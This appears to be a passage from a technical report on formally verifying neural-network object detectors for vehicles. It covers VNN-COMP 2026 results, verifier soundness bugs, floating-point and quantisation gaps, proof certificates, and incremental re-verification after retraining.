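In the 2026 competition, all 24 benchmarks in the main track came in both versions of VNN-LIB. The extended track had six benchmarks, four of them in version 2.0 only. Ladner and colleagues report that the tools could handle most of the new files and used the old ones when a new file contained something they did not support. The organisers want to use only version 2.0 from next year.

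### What still has to go into the network

VNN-LIB 2.0 supports addition, subtraction, multiplication and comparison, but not division, maximum, minimum or trigonometric functions. Roy and colleagues write that version 1.0 had the same arithmetic, while Ladner and colleagues say that it couldn't express linear arithmetic conditions. In practice, a property can use only the operations that the chosen verifier accepts. For example, version 2.0 doesn't require verifiers to support products of variables.

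The creators of two competition benchmarks worked around such limits by modifying the network. One benchmark checks a network that predicts the state of a power grid, and its creators moved sines and cosines into the network because the property format doesn't have them. The other concerns the taxiing aircraft from the fourth section. The condition to be checked depends on both the input and the output, so the creators added a connection that copies the input to the output.

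For a detector, the division of work looks roughly like this:

| Condition | Where to put it |
|---|---|
| Correct label, sufficient confidence | Property file, as comparisons |
| The box contains the whole pedestrian | Property file, as four comparisons |
| IoU of at least τ | Network, because it needs maximum, minimum and products |
| One of many boxes finds the object | Property file for a few boxes, network for hundreds |
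| Pixel limits that depend on a camera angle | Property file, with the angle as an extra input |
| Changes from a generative network | Network, in front of the detector |

NMS does not fit well in either place. A property file could encode its rules for every pair of boxes, but 845 boxes make 356,590 pairs, and each pair's overlap depends on eight coordinates. A separate check like the one Liu and colleagues developed is more practical, as long as it receives guaranteed ranges.

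Some verifiers also accept less than the format allows. NNV's *ONNX & VNNLIB Support* describes a function that reads a VNN-LIB file as a list of lower limits, a list of upper limits and a set of linear conditions on the output. This structure has no obvious place for a condition that links two pixels.

### What the competition shows about automation

VNN-COMP 2026 is the best evidence that software can run such pipelines unattended. The teams' installation scripts had to obtain any licences their tools needed. The organisers then ran the tools on rented Amazon computers of similar cost. Teams could choose one of two machines with a GPU or a third with 64 processor cores and no GPU. Ten tools used the newer GPU machine and three used the one without a GPU.

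The two tracks contained 3,618 queries with time limits totalling 147.5 hours, or about six days for one tool. The organisers have since published their evaluation platform, which runs a tool in an isolated software environment on any suitable server. A carmaker could use it as a starting point for its own pipeline.

The report mentions eleven teams but lists thirteen tools. These numbers are consistent if Stony Brook University and Vanderbilt University each count as one team, since each entered two tools.

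Every benchmark has equal weight in the final score. The best tool on a benchmark gets 100 points, and the others get a proportional share. For example, if the best tool solves 50 queries and earns 500 raw points, a tool with 40 correct results (400 points) and one wrong result (−150) has 250 raw points, which become 50 points. The main track has 24 benchmarks, so the maximum is 2,400. alpha-beta-CROWN won with 2,344.0 points, ahead of Vibecheck with 2,278.6. alpha-beta-CROWN also took first place in the extended track with the full 600 points, so no tool did better on any of its six benchmarks.

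These results come from benchmarks that the teams knew in advance. The teams discussed the benchmarks between April and June and submitted their tools by mid-July, with settings they chose themselves. NNV, for example, adapts its method to each benchmark. An engineer with a new detector has no such settings, and the organisers aim to reduce tuning in future competitions.

SuperSimple's results are a better guide to what a non-specialist can expect. Its developer built it partly because the best verifiers are complex to configure. It solved 46% of the main track's queries (1,551 of 3,373) without a GPU, while alpha-beta-CROWN solved 94% with one.

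### Choosing a verifier

The table compares the five highest-ranked tools in the main track. The licence column includes restrictions that Ladner and colleagues mention, such as other software a tool needs.

| Tool | Score (solved queries) | Main methods | Hardware | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| alpha-beta-CROWN | 2,344.0 (3,164) | Linear bounds, branch and bound | CPU or GPU | Gurobi for some benchmarks |
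| Vibecheck | 2,278.6 (3,108) | Linear bounds, zonotopes, star sets, branch and bound | GPU | Gurobi, according to its developers |
| PyRAT | 1,813.6 (2,679) | Zonotopes, branch and bound | CPU or GPU | Closed source, free for academic research |
| NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 (2,637) | Logical search with bounds | GPU | Gurobi |
| NNV | 1,149.5 (1,991) | Star sets | Mostly CPU | MATLAB |

A zonotope describes a set of values as a centre plus several shifts, each multiplied by a factor between −1 and 1. Units can share factors, so the verifier can calculate, for example, that x and −x always cancel out. Star sets work similarly but can also include linear conditions on the factors, which makes them more precise and usually slower. NeuralSAT uses a technique from logic solvers. When it finds that a combination of active and inactive units is impossible, it records the reason and uses it to avoid similar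 combinations later.

The first thing to check is whether a tool supports every operation in the detector's network. The descriptions of alpha-beta-CROWN and PyRAT both mention convolutional, recurrent and Transformer networks. Alpha-beta-CROWN's also lists residual connections and several kinds of pooling, and PyRAT's lists softmax and rounding down. NNV covers convolutional networks and networks that label every pixel of an image. The descriptions of NeuralSAT and Vibecheck don't list operations, but both tools entered every benchmark in the main track, including the vision transformers and YOLO.

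Licences can determine which tool a company uses. PyRAT's free licence is for academic research, so a carmaker would need a different agreement. Vibecheck's requirements are less clear, because the report's overview lists no external licence but the tool's description mentions Gurobi, a commercial solver. n2v, a new Python version of NNV, is fully open source, but it came eighth.

The ranking also does not show differences in reliability. The organisers recorded 94 results from NeuralSAT that were wrong or lacked a counterexample, one from alpha-beta-CROWN, and none from Vibecheck, PyRAT or NNV. SobolBox, which came twelfth, can return "safe" from samples alone. Its developer calls these verdicts unsound, but a script that reads only the verdict would treat them as proofs.

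Marabou, DNNV and ModelVerification.jl did not take part in 2026. Marabou uses the SMT approach from the second section and did well on small networks. In 2021, it supported 12 ONNX operations, compared with 31 for DNNV. The current version may differ, but this gap shows why DNNV was useful, since it rewrites networks for verifiers rather than verifying them itself. Common file formats have since replaced much of what DNNV did, but its methods for simplifying networks and adding property layers are still relevant.

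ModelVerification.jl, which Wei and colleagues wrote in Julia, combines several verification methods in one package. It runs on CPUs and GPUs and supports convolution, pooling, batch normalisation, residual connections, and ReLU, sigmoid or tanh activations. It can also directly represent all mixtures of several images, as in the pasted-object experiments in the fourth section. In a test with a black 6 by 6 block on 100 small CIFAR-10 photographs, it settled every query for two classifiers, proving 54 properties for one in 94 seconds in total and 72 for a slightly larger one in 1,086 seconds. These networks have only 112,000 and 123,000 parameters, so the test is little evidence of how the package would perform on large detectors.

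### A verifier written by a coding agent

Among the 13 tool descriptions, only Vibecheck's mentions an AI coding agent. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University created the tool over two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, mostly using the Opus 4.8 model. They call it "vibe-coded", a common term for software that a language model writes from a person's instructions. Other teams may have used coding agents without mentioning it.

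Second place is remarkable for a tool built in two months. Vibecheck solved only 56 fewer queries in the main track than alpha-beta-CROWN, which builds on research going back to 2018. Vibecheck's two developers also worked on nnenum, an older verifier that came eleventh, although nnenum ran without a GPU and entered far fewer benchmarks. But Vibecheck relies largely on methods other researchers had already published, and Bak has developed verifiers for years. Its success shows that experts can use a coding agent to implement known methods quickly, but is much weaker evidence that someone without this background could do the same.

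The competition provided an independent check of the generated code, but any incorrect verdict among Vibecheck's 1,947 "safe" results would have been detected only if another tool had found a valid counterexample. No errors were recorded, which is encouraging but doesn't prove that the program is sound.

A carmaker might also use a coding agent for a smaller job, such as adding a missing operation to an existing verifier. A mistake in the bounds for that operation could lead to false proofs. ACT, another entrant, checks for such errors by running the network on sample inputs and testing whether all the values lie within the calculated bounds. A value outside the bounds reveals a bug, but the samples may miss some bugs.

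Language models can also write property files, which need the same checks on the original image and on a query with a known answer as files from a hand-written script. A type checker can find an output with the wrong shape, and the check on the original image can reveal a reversed comparison. Neither would catch an IoU threshold of 0.05 instead of 0.5, because a good detector meets both thresholds. Someone has to read the thresholds, but if a script fills in a single template for all 1,500 queries, that person only needs to read the template and the list of values.

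## Can a verifier's verdict be trusted for the detector that runs in the car?

A verifier reads a network from an ONNX file and proves something about a mathematical function. The car runs a program on a chip. A "safe" verdict can therefore fail to hold in the car for three separate reasons:

1. The verifier has a bug, and the proof is wrong even for the function in the file.
2. The proof is right for exact real numbers, but the car's computer rounds its results.
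3. The chip runs a converted version of the network, with coarser weights and rearranged operations.

### Bugs in verifiers

A false proof looks just like a real one until a tool finds a counterexample. Zhou and colleagues describe a case from the 2023 competition in which Marabou reported proofs for the entire vision-transformer benchmark. The proofs later turned out to be unsound because of problems with an external solver, and no other tool had found a counterexample to expose them.

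SoundnessBench, the set of small networks with hidden counterexamples from the first section, avoids this problem because its creators planted the counterexamples themselves. They trained the networks to resist attacks everywhere else and to be wrong at the planted points by only a small margin, which makes those points harder for attacks to find. Half of the inputs have no planted counterexample, so developers can't assume that a "safe" verdict is always wrong.

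The benchmark exposed errors in three of the four verifiers that Zhou and colleagues tested:

- On one network with average pooling, alpha-beta-CROWN and NeuralSAT wrongly proved all nine queries with planted counterexamples when they split hidden units. Both tools used the same library, auto_LiRPA, to calculate bounds. The library assumed that each pooling window starts where the previous one ends, and it gave no warning when this was false. Its developers have since fixed the bug.
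- The 2023 version of Marabou wrongly proved 29 of 30 such queries on two vision transformers and a network with tanh activations. Its developers suspect the interaction with the solver Gurobi, but the exact cause is unknown.
- PyRAT made no errors, although it did not support the transformers.

The pooling bug shows that agreement between two verifiers is weak evidence if they share code. SuperSimple and alpha-beta-CROWN both use auto_LiRPA, so a verdict from alpha-beta-CROWN should be checked with a tool that has its own bound calculations.

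Every query in the 2025 competition's version of SoundnessBench had a counterexample, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. Any "safe" verdict therefore probably indicated a bug, but a tool that never returned "safe" would have looked sound. The 2026 version seems to include some safe queries too, since five tools each proved 14 of its 60 queries.

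Another benchmark, SAT ReLU, derives its correct verdicts from logical formulas. It contains 100 small networks, each translated from a random formula of the kind described in the second section. Fifty of the formulas can be satisfied by some choice of true and false values, and fifty cannot. Half of the queries can therefore expose false proofs, and the other half false alarms. But the networks are fully connected and have only one hidden layer, so the benchmark cannot reveal bugs in how a verifier handles convolution or pooling, which a detector needs.

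### What counts as a valid counterexample

In the competition, a wrong verdict loses 15 times as many points as a correct one gains, so guessing raises a tool's expected score only if it is right more than 15 times out of 16. If tools disagree, the one that reports "unsafe" must supply a valid counterexample. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that violated the query's conditions by a small tolerance, to allow for rounding. Ladner and colleagues explain that this tolerance changes the problem. For example, suppose a network has one input x between 0.494 and 0.502, and the property to prove is that h(x) = 0.50205 − x is positive. The smallest possible value of h is 0.00005, so the property is true. If the rules also accept inputs up to 0.0001 outside the range, x = 0.5021 becomes a counterexample, because h is then −0.00005. One tool could prove the original property and another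 could refute the relaxed one, and both would count as correct.

Since 2026, the input must meet the query's conditions exactly. The organisers ignore any output values that the tool supplies and run the network themselves, using a fixed version of the program ONNX Runtime on a CPU. There are three possible results:

- If the output also meets the conditions exactly, the counterexample is correct and overrules any "safe" verdict from another tool.
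- If the output misses a condition by no more than 0.0001, the counterexample is "correct with tolerance". The tool receives full points, but other tools keep their points for a "safe" verdict.
- Otherwise, the result is incorrect and the tool loses 150 points.

The intermediate class protects tools from penalties for tiny rounding differences, but it also lets contradictory answers both earn points. In the example, a tool could submit x = 0.502, where h is 0.00005 instead of zero or less, and receive the same 10 points as a tool that proved the property. Ladner and colleagues describe the rule as a compromise. A fixed software version makes borderline decisions reproducible, but a different version or chip might give a different result.

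### Wrong results in the 2026 competition

Eight of the 13 tools received penalties in the main track:

| Tool | Penalties | Where they occurred |
|---|---|---|
| Agate | 955 | 17 benchmarks |
| NeuralSAT | 94 | 86 in sentence classification, 8 in SoundnessBench |
| nnenum | 58 | 54 in sentence classification, 4 elsewhere |
| SuperSimple | 14 | SAT ReLU |
| ACT | 10 | 7 in distribution shift, 3 in aircraft collision avoidance |
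| SobolBox | 2 | Distance to a vehicle |
| CORA | 1 | SAT ReLU |
| alpha-beta-CROWN | 1 | SoundnessBench |

These totals combine false "safe" verdicts with missing or invalid counterexamples, which are much less dangerous. Agate's developer attributes invalid counterexamples to a late bug in the code that processed them. ACT correctly solved 46 of the 47 collision-avoidance queries that have counterexamples, so at most one of its three penalties can come from a false "safe" verdict, and at least two must have been false alarms.

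Alpha-beta-CROWN's only penalty came from a benchmark that its own developers had proposed. In SoundnessBench, alpha-beta-CROWN found 45 valid counterexamples and Vibecheck found 39, so some current tools can find many of the hidden ones.

A tool can also earn points for a "safe" verdict it has not proved. SobolBox can return "safe" from samples alone, and it received credit for nine such verdicts in the vehicle-distance benchmark, where no other tool proved more than eight properties.

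No tool was penalised on the YOLO benchmark, but no tool found a counterexample there either, so the organisers could not have detected a false proof. The 50 proofs by PyRAT, which uses zonotopes, give some independent support to the 66 by alpha-beta-CROWN. The CCTSDB-YOLO benchmark is a better test because most of its queries have counterexamples. None of the four tools that solved it received a penalty.

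### Why the order of additions matters

Even a verifier without bugs can prove a property that fails on a real computer. Neural networks usually use floating-point numbers, which have a limited number of digits, so computers must round the results of calculations. The result of a long sum can therefore depend on the order of the additions.

A computer that keeps three significant digits can get two different results when it adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. From left to right, 100 + 0.4 = 100.4, which rounds to 100, and adding the second 0.4 gives 100 again. If the computer adds the small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 = 100.8 rounds to 101. The order of addition therefore determines whether the sum exceeds a threshold of 100.5.

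In the common 32-bit format, the next number that can be stored after 2²⁴ (16,777,216) is 16,777,218. Calculated from left to right, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ therefore gives 0, while 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ + 1 gives 1. The 64-bit format gives 1 for both.

Szász and colleagues show why careful rounding in the verifier does not solve this. A verifier can round every lower limit down and every upper limit up. But if it adds 1 + 1 + 2²⁴ from left to right, nothing needs rounding, so both limits are 16,777,218. A chip that starts with 2²⁴ rounds away each 1 when it adds it and returns 16,777,216, which is outside the verifier's range. Szász and colleagues therefore distinguish theoretical soundness, which concerns the exact result, from practical soundness, which concerns every result that the deployed network can produce.

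Interval bounds hold for the detector in the car if the verifier adds numbers in the same order and format as the car's chip. But the order depends on the hardware, the software library and the number of images that the computer processes together. It can also vary randomly between runs when many processor cores work in parallel. To cover all cases, a verifier would have to find the order with the worst result. Szász and colleagues suspect that this problem is NP-hard, and they prove that simple rules, such as adding the largest numbers first, do not always find the worst order.

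### Networks that behave differently on different computers

To test real verifiers, Szász and colleagues added a hidden unit to a small classifier for handwritten digits. The unit detects how the computer does arithmetic. They built one type that detects the number format and three that detect the order of additions. Depending on the result, the network either works normally, with 98.11% accuracy, or shifts its output scores by one class, which reduces accuracy to 0.11%.

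They ran the networks with the order detectors in eight environments, one for each combination of software library (PyTorch or Flux), processor (CPU or GPU) and batch size (one or ten images). They then gave all the networks to eight verifiers, three of which were the branch-and-bound method based on beta-CROWN with different settings. In the table, ω stands for 2²⁴ or 2⁵³, depending on the number format.

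| What the hidden unit calculates | Environments with wrong behaviour | Verifiers that missed it |
|---|---|---|
| ω + 1 − ω, to detect the number format | The chosen format (32-bit or 64-bit) | All eight |
| Order 1: blocks that add up to ω, a one, then blocks that add up to −ω, repeated | 5 of 8 | None |
| Order 2: 512 small numbers that add up to 2, then ω − ω | 1 of 8 | Four |
| Order 3: 512 ones, then ω − ω | 0 of 8 | All eight |

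With Order 1, PyTorch on a GPU misclassified almost every image when processing them one at a time, but worked normally with batches of ten. An engineer who tested in batches would have missed the failure in a car that processes single images.

The verifiers that missed a detector typically returned "safe" for 94 to 97 of 100 images. Every tool caught Order 1, but this isn't evidence of practical soundness, because exact arithmetic also triggers the wrong behaviour in that network and any theoretically sound verifier has to catch it. MIPVerify, MN-BaB, beta-CROWN and GCP-CROWN missed Order 2. The other four verifiers caught it. Szász and colleagues attribute this to luck because they could prove that the underlying methods offer no guarantee.

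The tools differ in how they treat their own rounding errors. MIPVerify rounds its intervals outwards, and DeepPoly and DeepZ add explicit error terms. According to Szász and colleagues, the two methods from the alpha-beta-CROWN framework ignored rounding errors. If a tool ignores them, a bound only slightly above zero is uncertain even for a network computed in exact arithmetic.

These experiments show that a sound verifier can miss a deliberate trap, but not how often rounding makes an ordinary detector fail. The traps need weights of about 4 million or more, and Szász and colleagues admit that such traps are easy to spot, although an attacker could spread them over several layers. None of the eight environments triggered Order 3, so the failure that the verifiers missed in that case is possible in principle but did not occur in the tests.

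For an ordinary unit, the effect is much smaller. A first-layer unit with 27 inputs between 0 and 1 and weights between −1 and 1 needs 26 additions. In the 32-bit format, each addition produces a number no larger than 27, with a rounding error of at most 27/2²⁴, so the total error from the additions is at most about 0.00004. In a 16-bit format, the same calculation gives 0.34.

Szász and colleagues conclude that verification should target the deployed network. They do not offer a verifier that does this, and they expect one to need strong assumptions, such as a deterministic computer with a known order of operations.

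### From the exported file to the vehicle's chip

Before a detector runs on a small AI chip, engineers often quantise it, replacing its floating-point numbers with integers of, for example, 8 bits. If the weights range from −1 to 1, 8 bits allow 256 values at intervals of 2/255, so rounding changes each weight by at most 1/255. For the unit with 27 inputs, these changes can add up to 27/255, or about 0.11.

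A perturbation of one brightness step can also change this unit by at most 27/255. In the worst case, quantisation therefore changes a first-layer unit as much as any perturbation in the set can, but the proof for the original network covers only the change from the perturbation.

The compiler then adapts the network to the chip. It may fuse a convolution, a batch normalisation and an activation into one operation. In exact arithmetic this doesn't change the output, but the fused operation rounds at different points. The compiler can also contain bugs. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* calls the difference between the verified model and the running program the implementation gap.

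One remedy is to prove the property with a margin. If the deployed value of h never differs from the exported one by more than δ, proving h(x) > δ for the exported detector also proves the property for the deployed one. In the VNN-LIB file from the previous section, this means replacing the 0.0 in the last line with δ. Because h in that file combines a position score in square pixels with confidence and label scores, the script should instead subtract a separate margin from each score. Finding δ is the hard part, because testing random images can show how large the difference usually is, but a guarantee requires analyzing every layer.

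The other remedy is to verify the quantised network itself. Integer addition gives the same result in any order as long as no sum exceeds the largest number the chip can store, so this part of the rounding problem disappears. Szász and colleagues mention fixed-point arithmetic, which works with scaled integers, as a possible way to achieve practical soundness.

But quantisation makes the bounds harder to calculate. Rounding turns a smooth line into a staircase. For steps of size s, a verifier can use

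z − s/2 ≤ round(z) ≤ z + s/2

This adds an error at every rounded value, and removing it completely would require splitting the range at every step. The competition's traffic-sign benchmark is an extreme case because its networks use only the values −1 and 1 for most weights and activations. A unit's output can therefore jump between −1 and 1 if the sign of its input can change. No tool proved any of the benchmark's properties, though most of them were false (see the fifth section). The most accurate of these networks recognises 96.45% of German traffic signs, so strongly quantised networks can be useful even though they are hard to verify.

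### Proofs that a second program can check

A verifier can also supply a certificate with each "safe" verdict. A small, separate program then checks the certificate, so nobody has to trust the verifier.

For example, the verifier had to prove that y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.5) is at most 0.6 for the second small network in the section on proof methods. It may try many values of α and many splits before it succeeds, but the certificate only needs to state the final split, at x = 0, and the final α, which is 1 for the second unit when x is positive. The checker confirms that the two cases cover every x, and that y is 0 in the first and at most x − (x − 0.5) = 0.5 in the second. The checker can use exact fractions, so rounding errors in the verifier do not matter.

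For verifiers based on linear programming, the certificate is a list of multipliers. The checker multiplies each condition by its multiplier and adds the results. If the sum is an impossible statement such as 0 ≥ 0.2, no counterexample exists in that case.

Isac and colleagues added such certificates to Marabou in 2022. In tests on the aircraft collision-avoidance networks, which have only 300 ReLU units, they obtained certificates for almost all proofs with little extra running time. Large networks are more demanding because the certificate grows with the number of cases. A certificate with one four-byte number for each of 100,000 units in each of 10,000 cases would take up 4 gigabytes, and the checker would have to recalculate the bounds for every case.

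Zhou and colleagues point out that such methods are tied to a specific verifier and cannot test most other tools. Ladner and colleagues note growing research on certificates, including work by NeuralSAT's developers, and name mandatory certificates as a longer-term goal for the competition. The competition did not require them in 2026, so the proofs for the YOLO benchmark still depend on trust in the verifiers. A certificate also covers only the network in the file and does not address how that network differs from the one running on the chip.

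### Checks that can run unattended

Software can run all the following checks without supervision, but an engineer still has to investigate disagreements, choose the margins and find out the order in which the chip adds numbers.

| Check | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Run SAT ReLU and SoundnessBench after each verifier update | Bugs in operations that the test networks use | Bugs in all other operations |
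| Repeat "safe" verdicts with a verifier that has its own bound calculations | A bug in one of the two tools | An error in the network or property file that both tools read |
| Run each counterexample in ONNX Runtime and on the chip | False alarms, and failures that occur on only one of them | False "safe" verdicts |
| Check certificates, if the verifier produces them | False proofs | Differences between the file and the chip |
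| Compare the exported and deployed detectors on random images from each perturbation set | Conversion errors and typical rounding differences | Rare images with larger differences |
| Search the network for extremely large weights | Simple traps like those of Szász and colleagues | Traps spread over several layers |
| Compare library versions, number format and batch size with the approved settings | Unplanned changes to the way the chip calculates | Random changes in the order of additions |

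## How can verification be repeated every time the detector is retrained?

A proof applies to one set of weights. The second network in the section on proof methods, y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.5), never exceeds 0.5 for x between −1 and 1, so the property "y is at most 0.6" is true. Suppose retraining multiplies the first ReLU by 1.3. At x = 1 the output is 1.3 − 0.5 = 0.8, and the property is false. If the new factor is 1.05 instead, the highest output is 0.55 and the property is still true, but the old proof does not show this because it used a factor of 1.

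A detector's weights change often. *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues, 2023) lists compression, fine-tuning, the repair of known errors and transfer to a new task as common reasons. A carmaker may retrain a detector after collecting images in another country, adapt it to a new camera, or compress it for a cheaper chip, for example by quantisation or by pruning weights that contribute little. Some changes also alter the network's structure. For example, a higher-resolution camera adds units, and a new type of road sign adds outputs.

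Software teams often solve a similar problem with continuous integration, in which a server rebuilds and tests the program after every change. Verifiers for ordinary programs can reuse most of their earlier work because a typical change affects a small part of a large program. Ugare and colleagues point out that updating a neural network usually changes weights in one or many layers, so no large part of the old proof stays untouched.

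### The cost of starting from scratch

Suppose a test set has 500 road images with three objects each, and the verifier may spend 100 seconds on each query. For one perturbation size on one GPU, the run takes at most

500 × 3 × 100 s = 150,000 s, or about 42 hours

Running five perturbation sizes separately would take almost nine days. Singh (2022), in *Proof Sharing and Transfer for Boosting Neural Network Verification*, estimates that a safety-critical network has roughly 10,000 to 100,000 properties to verify. With the same time limit, verifying them would take 12 to 116 days on one GPU.

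The actual running time depends mostly on timeouts. In the YOLO benchmark from the fifth section, alpha-beta-CROWN needed about two seconds for most queries and left 6 of 72 undecided. With the same proportions, 1,375 of the 1,500 queries would take 46 minutes in total, while the other 125 would take three and a half hours without producing a verdict. A limit of 20 seconds per query would shorten the whole run to about an hour and a half. It would probably lose few proofs, since even the slower ones in that benchmark typically took much less than 20 seconds. A larger detector may need a longer limit, so an engineer should check the distribution of running times before choosing one.

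There are several other ways to shorten the run:

- **Attack first.** If an attack takes one second per query and finds counterexamples for 300 of the 1,500, the verifier has to examine only the other 1,200. The maximum falls from 42 to 34 hours, including the time for the attacks.
- **Use more machines.** The queries are independent, so 20 GPUs need just over two hours instead of 42. The cost in GPU hours stays the same.
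- **Run a fixed regression set after each change.** A set of 100 queries takes at most 2.8 hours on one GPU, or 17 minutes on ten. The full run can wait until a version is a candidate for release.
- **Use a faster search.** Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification*, split several units at once instead of calculating new limits after every split. This reduced the average time by 17% to 30% on 500 queries for digit and CIFAR-10 classifiers.

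After any retraining, the pipeline can first run all stored counterexamples through the new detector, which takes a fraction of a second per image. If an image still causes a misdetection, and the perturbation set and the condition are unchanged, then the new detector fails the corresponding query and the verifier doesn't need to run for that query.

### Reusing the splits from an earlier proof

Branch and bound creates a tree of cases, with the whole perturbation set at the top and two branches at each split. For a new version of the network, the verifier can start from the old proof's final cases, at the ends of the branches, instead of repeating the splits that led to them.

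With the factor of 1.05, the old tree for the small network still works. Its only split is at x = 0. For negative x, y is 0. Otherwise, the old choice of α = 1 gives y ≤ 1.05x − (x − 0.5) = 0.05x + 0.5, which is at most 0.55. With the factor of 1.3, the same calculation gives an upper bound of 0.8, so the verifier has to keep splitting and will find the counterexample at x = 1.

IVAN, Ugare and colleagues' tool, also prunes the old tree. For each split, it compares how much the lower limit improved in the two branches and takes the smaller gain. If that gain was too small, IVAN deletes the split and one of its branches and moves the other branch up. It also uses the recorded gains to choose later splits. In an example with four ReLU units, verification takes nine limit calculations from scratch, five when starting from the old final cases, and three when starting from the pruned tree.

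The proof is still sound because IVAN takes only the choice of splits from the old network and calculates every limit with the new weights. The tree still contains both sides of each remaining split, so the cases cover the whole perturbation set. A bad split only makes verification slower.

The old and new networks must have the same architecture, because the tree refers to individual units. They should also have similar weights. *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2025) includes both conditions in its definition of incremental verification. The following table shows how many times faster IVAN was than the same verifier without reuse:

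| Network (number of units) | 16-bit weights | 8-bit weights | Random changes of 2% | 5% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, fully connected (512) | 4.43 | 2.02 | 1.65 | 1.57 | 0.87 |
| Digits, convolutional (9,508) | 3.09 | 1.71 | 1.97 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| CIFAR-10 (4,852) | 2.52 | 1.78 | 1.29 | 1.09 | 0.69 |
| CIFAR-10, wide (6,244) | 1.87 | 1.53 | 1.42 | 1.08 | 0.96 |
| CIFAR-10, deep (6,756) | 3.21 | 1.25 | 1.32 | 1.06 | 1.05 |

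Values below 1 mean that reuse made verification slower. The gain varies greatly between queries. In the best case, pruning shrank a tree from 345 nodes to 28, and the time fell from 75.5 to 1.7 seconds. Queries that need few splits gain nothing and may take slightly longer, so IVAN would help little with most queries in the YOLO benchmark.

These results are more encouraging for compression than for retraining. Ugare and colleagues argue that even the random change of 2% alters a network more than quantisation, pruning or fine-tuning usually do, so reuse may also speed up verification after brief fine-tuning. But if a manufacturer retrains a detector from a new random starting point, unit 17 in the new network has no particular relation to unit 17 in the old one, and the old splits are useless. The speed-ups are also for a verifier that solves linear programs on a CPU. Bound propagation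 on a GPU can be far faster, so a verifier that uses it may well be faster from scratch than IVAN is with reuse.

If a new version has a regression, the verifier can stop as soon as it finds one counterexample. In *Efficient Incremental Verification of Neural Networks Guided by Counterexample Potentiality*, Guanqin Zhang, Zhenya Zhang and colleagues (2025) therefore start with the parts of the old tree most likely to contain one. They favour cases whose limit is far below zero and cases deep in the tree, where the approximation error is smaller and a negative limit is more likely to reflect a real violation. They tested their tool, Olive, on 1,445 queries for 15 pruned or quantised versions of digit and CIFAR-10 classifiers. It was clearly faster than IVAN when a counterexample existed and about as fast when the property was true.

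*Incremental Satisfiability Modulo Theory for Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2023) applies the same idea to SMT solving. If the old network had a counterexample, the solver first looks for a new one with the same combination of active and inactive units.

### When an old verdict survives a small change

For tiny changes, the old verdict can carry over without any new limits. Ugare and colleagues prove this for the case where only the weights of the last layer change. If the old tree gave a lower limit L above zero, the property still holds as long as

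size of the change ≤ L / (c · η)

The size of the change is the square root of the sum of all squared weight changes. The size of the property's coefficients, c, is calculated in the same way, and η is the largest possible size of the last layer's inputs. If the property compares two scores, c is √2. With L = 0.2 and η = 10, the limit is about 0.014. If 1,000 weights each change by 0.001, the size of the change is 0.032, which is above the limit. The rule could save work after a very small correction, but not after normal retraining.

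### Reusing regions inside the network

Another approach stores regions of values for a middle layer. Suppose two values in that layer are p and q, and the remaining layers calculate h = 1 + p − 2q. If p is between 0 and 1 and q is between 0 and 0.4, h is at least 0.2. The verifier can store this region as a template. If a later query's ranges for p and q lie inside the template, the query is proved at that layer and the verifier can skip the remaining layers.

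*Proof Transfer for Neural Network Verification* (Sprecher, Fischer and colleagues, 2021) introduced such templates for different queries on the same network. *Proof Transfer for Fast Certification of Multiple Approximate Neural Networks* (Ugare, Singh and Misailovic, 2022) extended them to quantised and pruned versions. Because the weights change, each template has to be checked again. If the formula becomes h = 1 + p − 2.2q, h is still at least 0.12 throughout the region, and this one check covers every query that ends up inside it. If the coefficient is 2.6 instead of 2.2, the lower bound is −0.04, so the region has to shrink.

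The method, called FANC, was up to 4.1 times faster than the verifier DeepZ for changes such as altered patches, rotation and brightening. However, it works only with incomplete verifiers, so some queries remain undecided however long it runs. Creating and checking templates can also take more work than it saves. *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks* (Das, Ugare and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that skips templates when they are unlikely to help. It was 1.3 times faster on average than an earlier method that used templates.

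### Savings within a single version

Two recent methods speed up a series of queries but require the network to stay the same. They can shorten the run for a retrained detector, but they reuse nothing from the previous detector's run.

*Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues, 2026) describes a verifier that stores combinations of active and inactive units that no counterexample can have. In the original small network, for example, the first unit cannot be inactive while the second is active, because x would have to be negative and at least 0.5. In a later query, the verifier first calculates limits for each case as usual. If these do not settle the case, a logic solver checks whether it contains one of the stored combinations. If it does, the verifier can discard the case without splitting it further.

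A conflict remains valid if the later query has the same network, a perturbation set inside the old one, and the same or a stricter definition of failure. A pipeline that tests several values of ε should therefore start with a large one, since its conflicts also apply to all smaller values. Retraining changes the network's weights, so old conflicts may no longer hold. For example, if the second unit becomes ReLU(x + 0.5), then x = −0.25 makes the first unit inactive and the second active. A verifier that kept the old conflict would skip such inputs and might return a false "safe" verdict, which makes an outdated conflict much more dangerous than an outdated split.

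Elsaleh and colleagues added their method to Marabou. When they searched for the largest safe ε for 1,000 digit images, the average time fell from 315.6 to 233.5 seconds, a 1.35-fold speed-up, and the number of solved images rose from 160 to 185. The speed-up was 1.92-fold on 491 queries from a spacecraft docking problem, where the verifier repeatedly halved input ranges. They also searched traffic-sign images for small sets of pixels that are enough to guarantee the network's answer, but reuse made these sets only about 0.5% smaller.

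Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen (2025), in *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, verify several images together. Their tool, BaVerLy, chooses images of the same class that activate similar units. It analyses them separately up to a middle layer, then covers all their possible values at that layer with one region and tries to prove the property for that region. If the proof fails, it removes the image most likely to have caused the failure and continues with the others. Joining the images at the input would not work, because even the two most similar digits in their test set differ by 0.33 in at least one pixel, far more than a typical ε.

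BaVerLy, which verifies images in groups, was on average 2.3 times faster than verifying them one by one, and up to 4.1 times faster, on digit and CIFAR-10 classifiers. Grouping is harder for a detector because two road images with cars in different places need different boxes, whereas all images of an eight must satisfy the same condition. Consecutive frames of a parked car might be similar enough to group, but a test set should not contain many of those.

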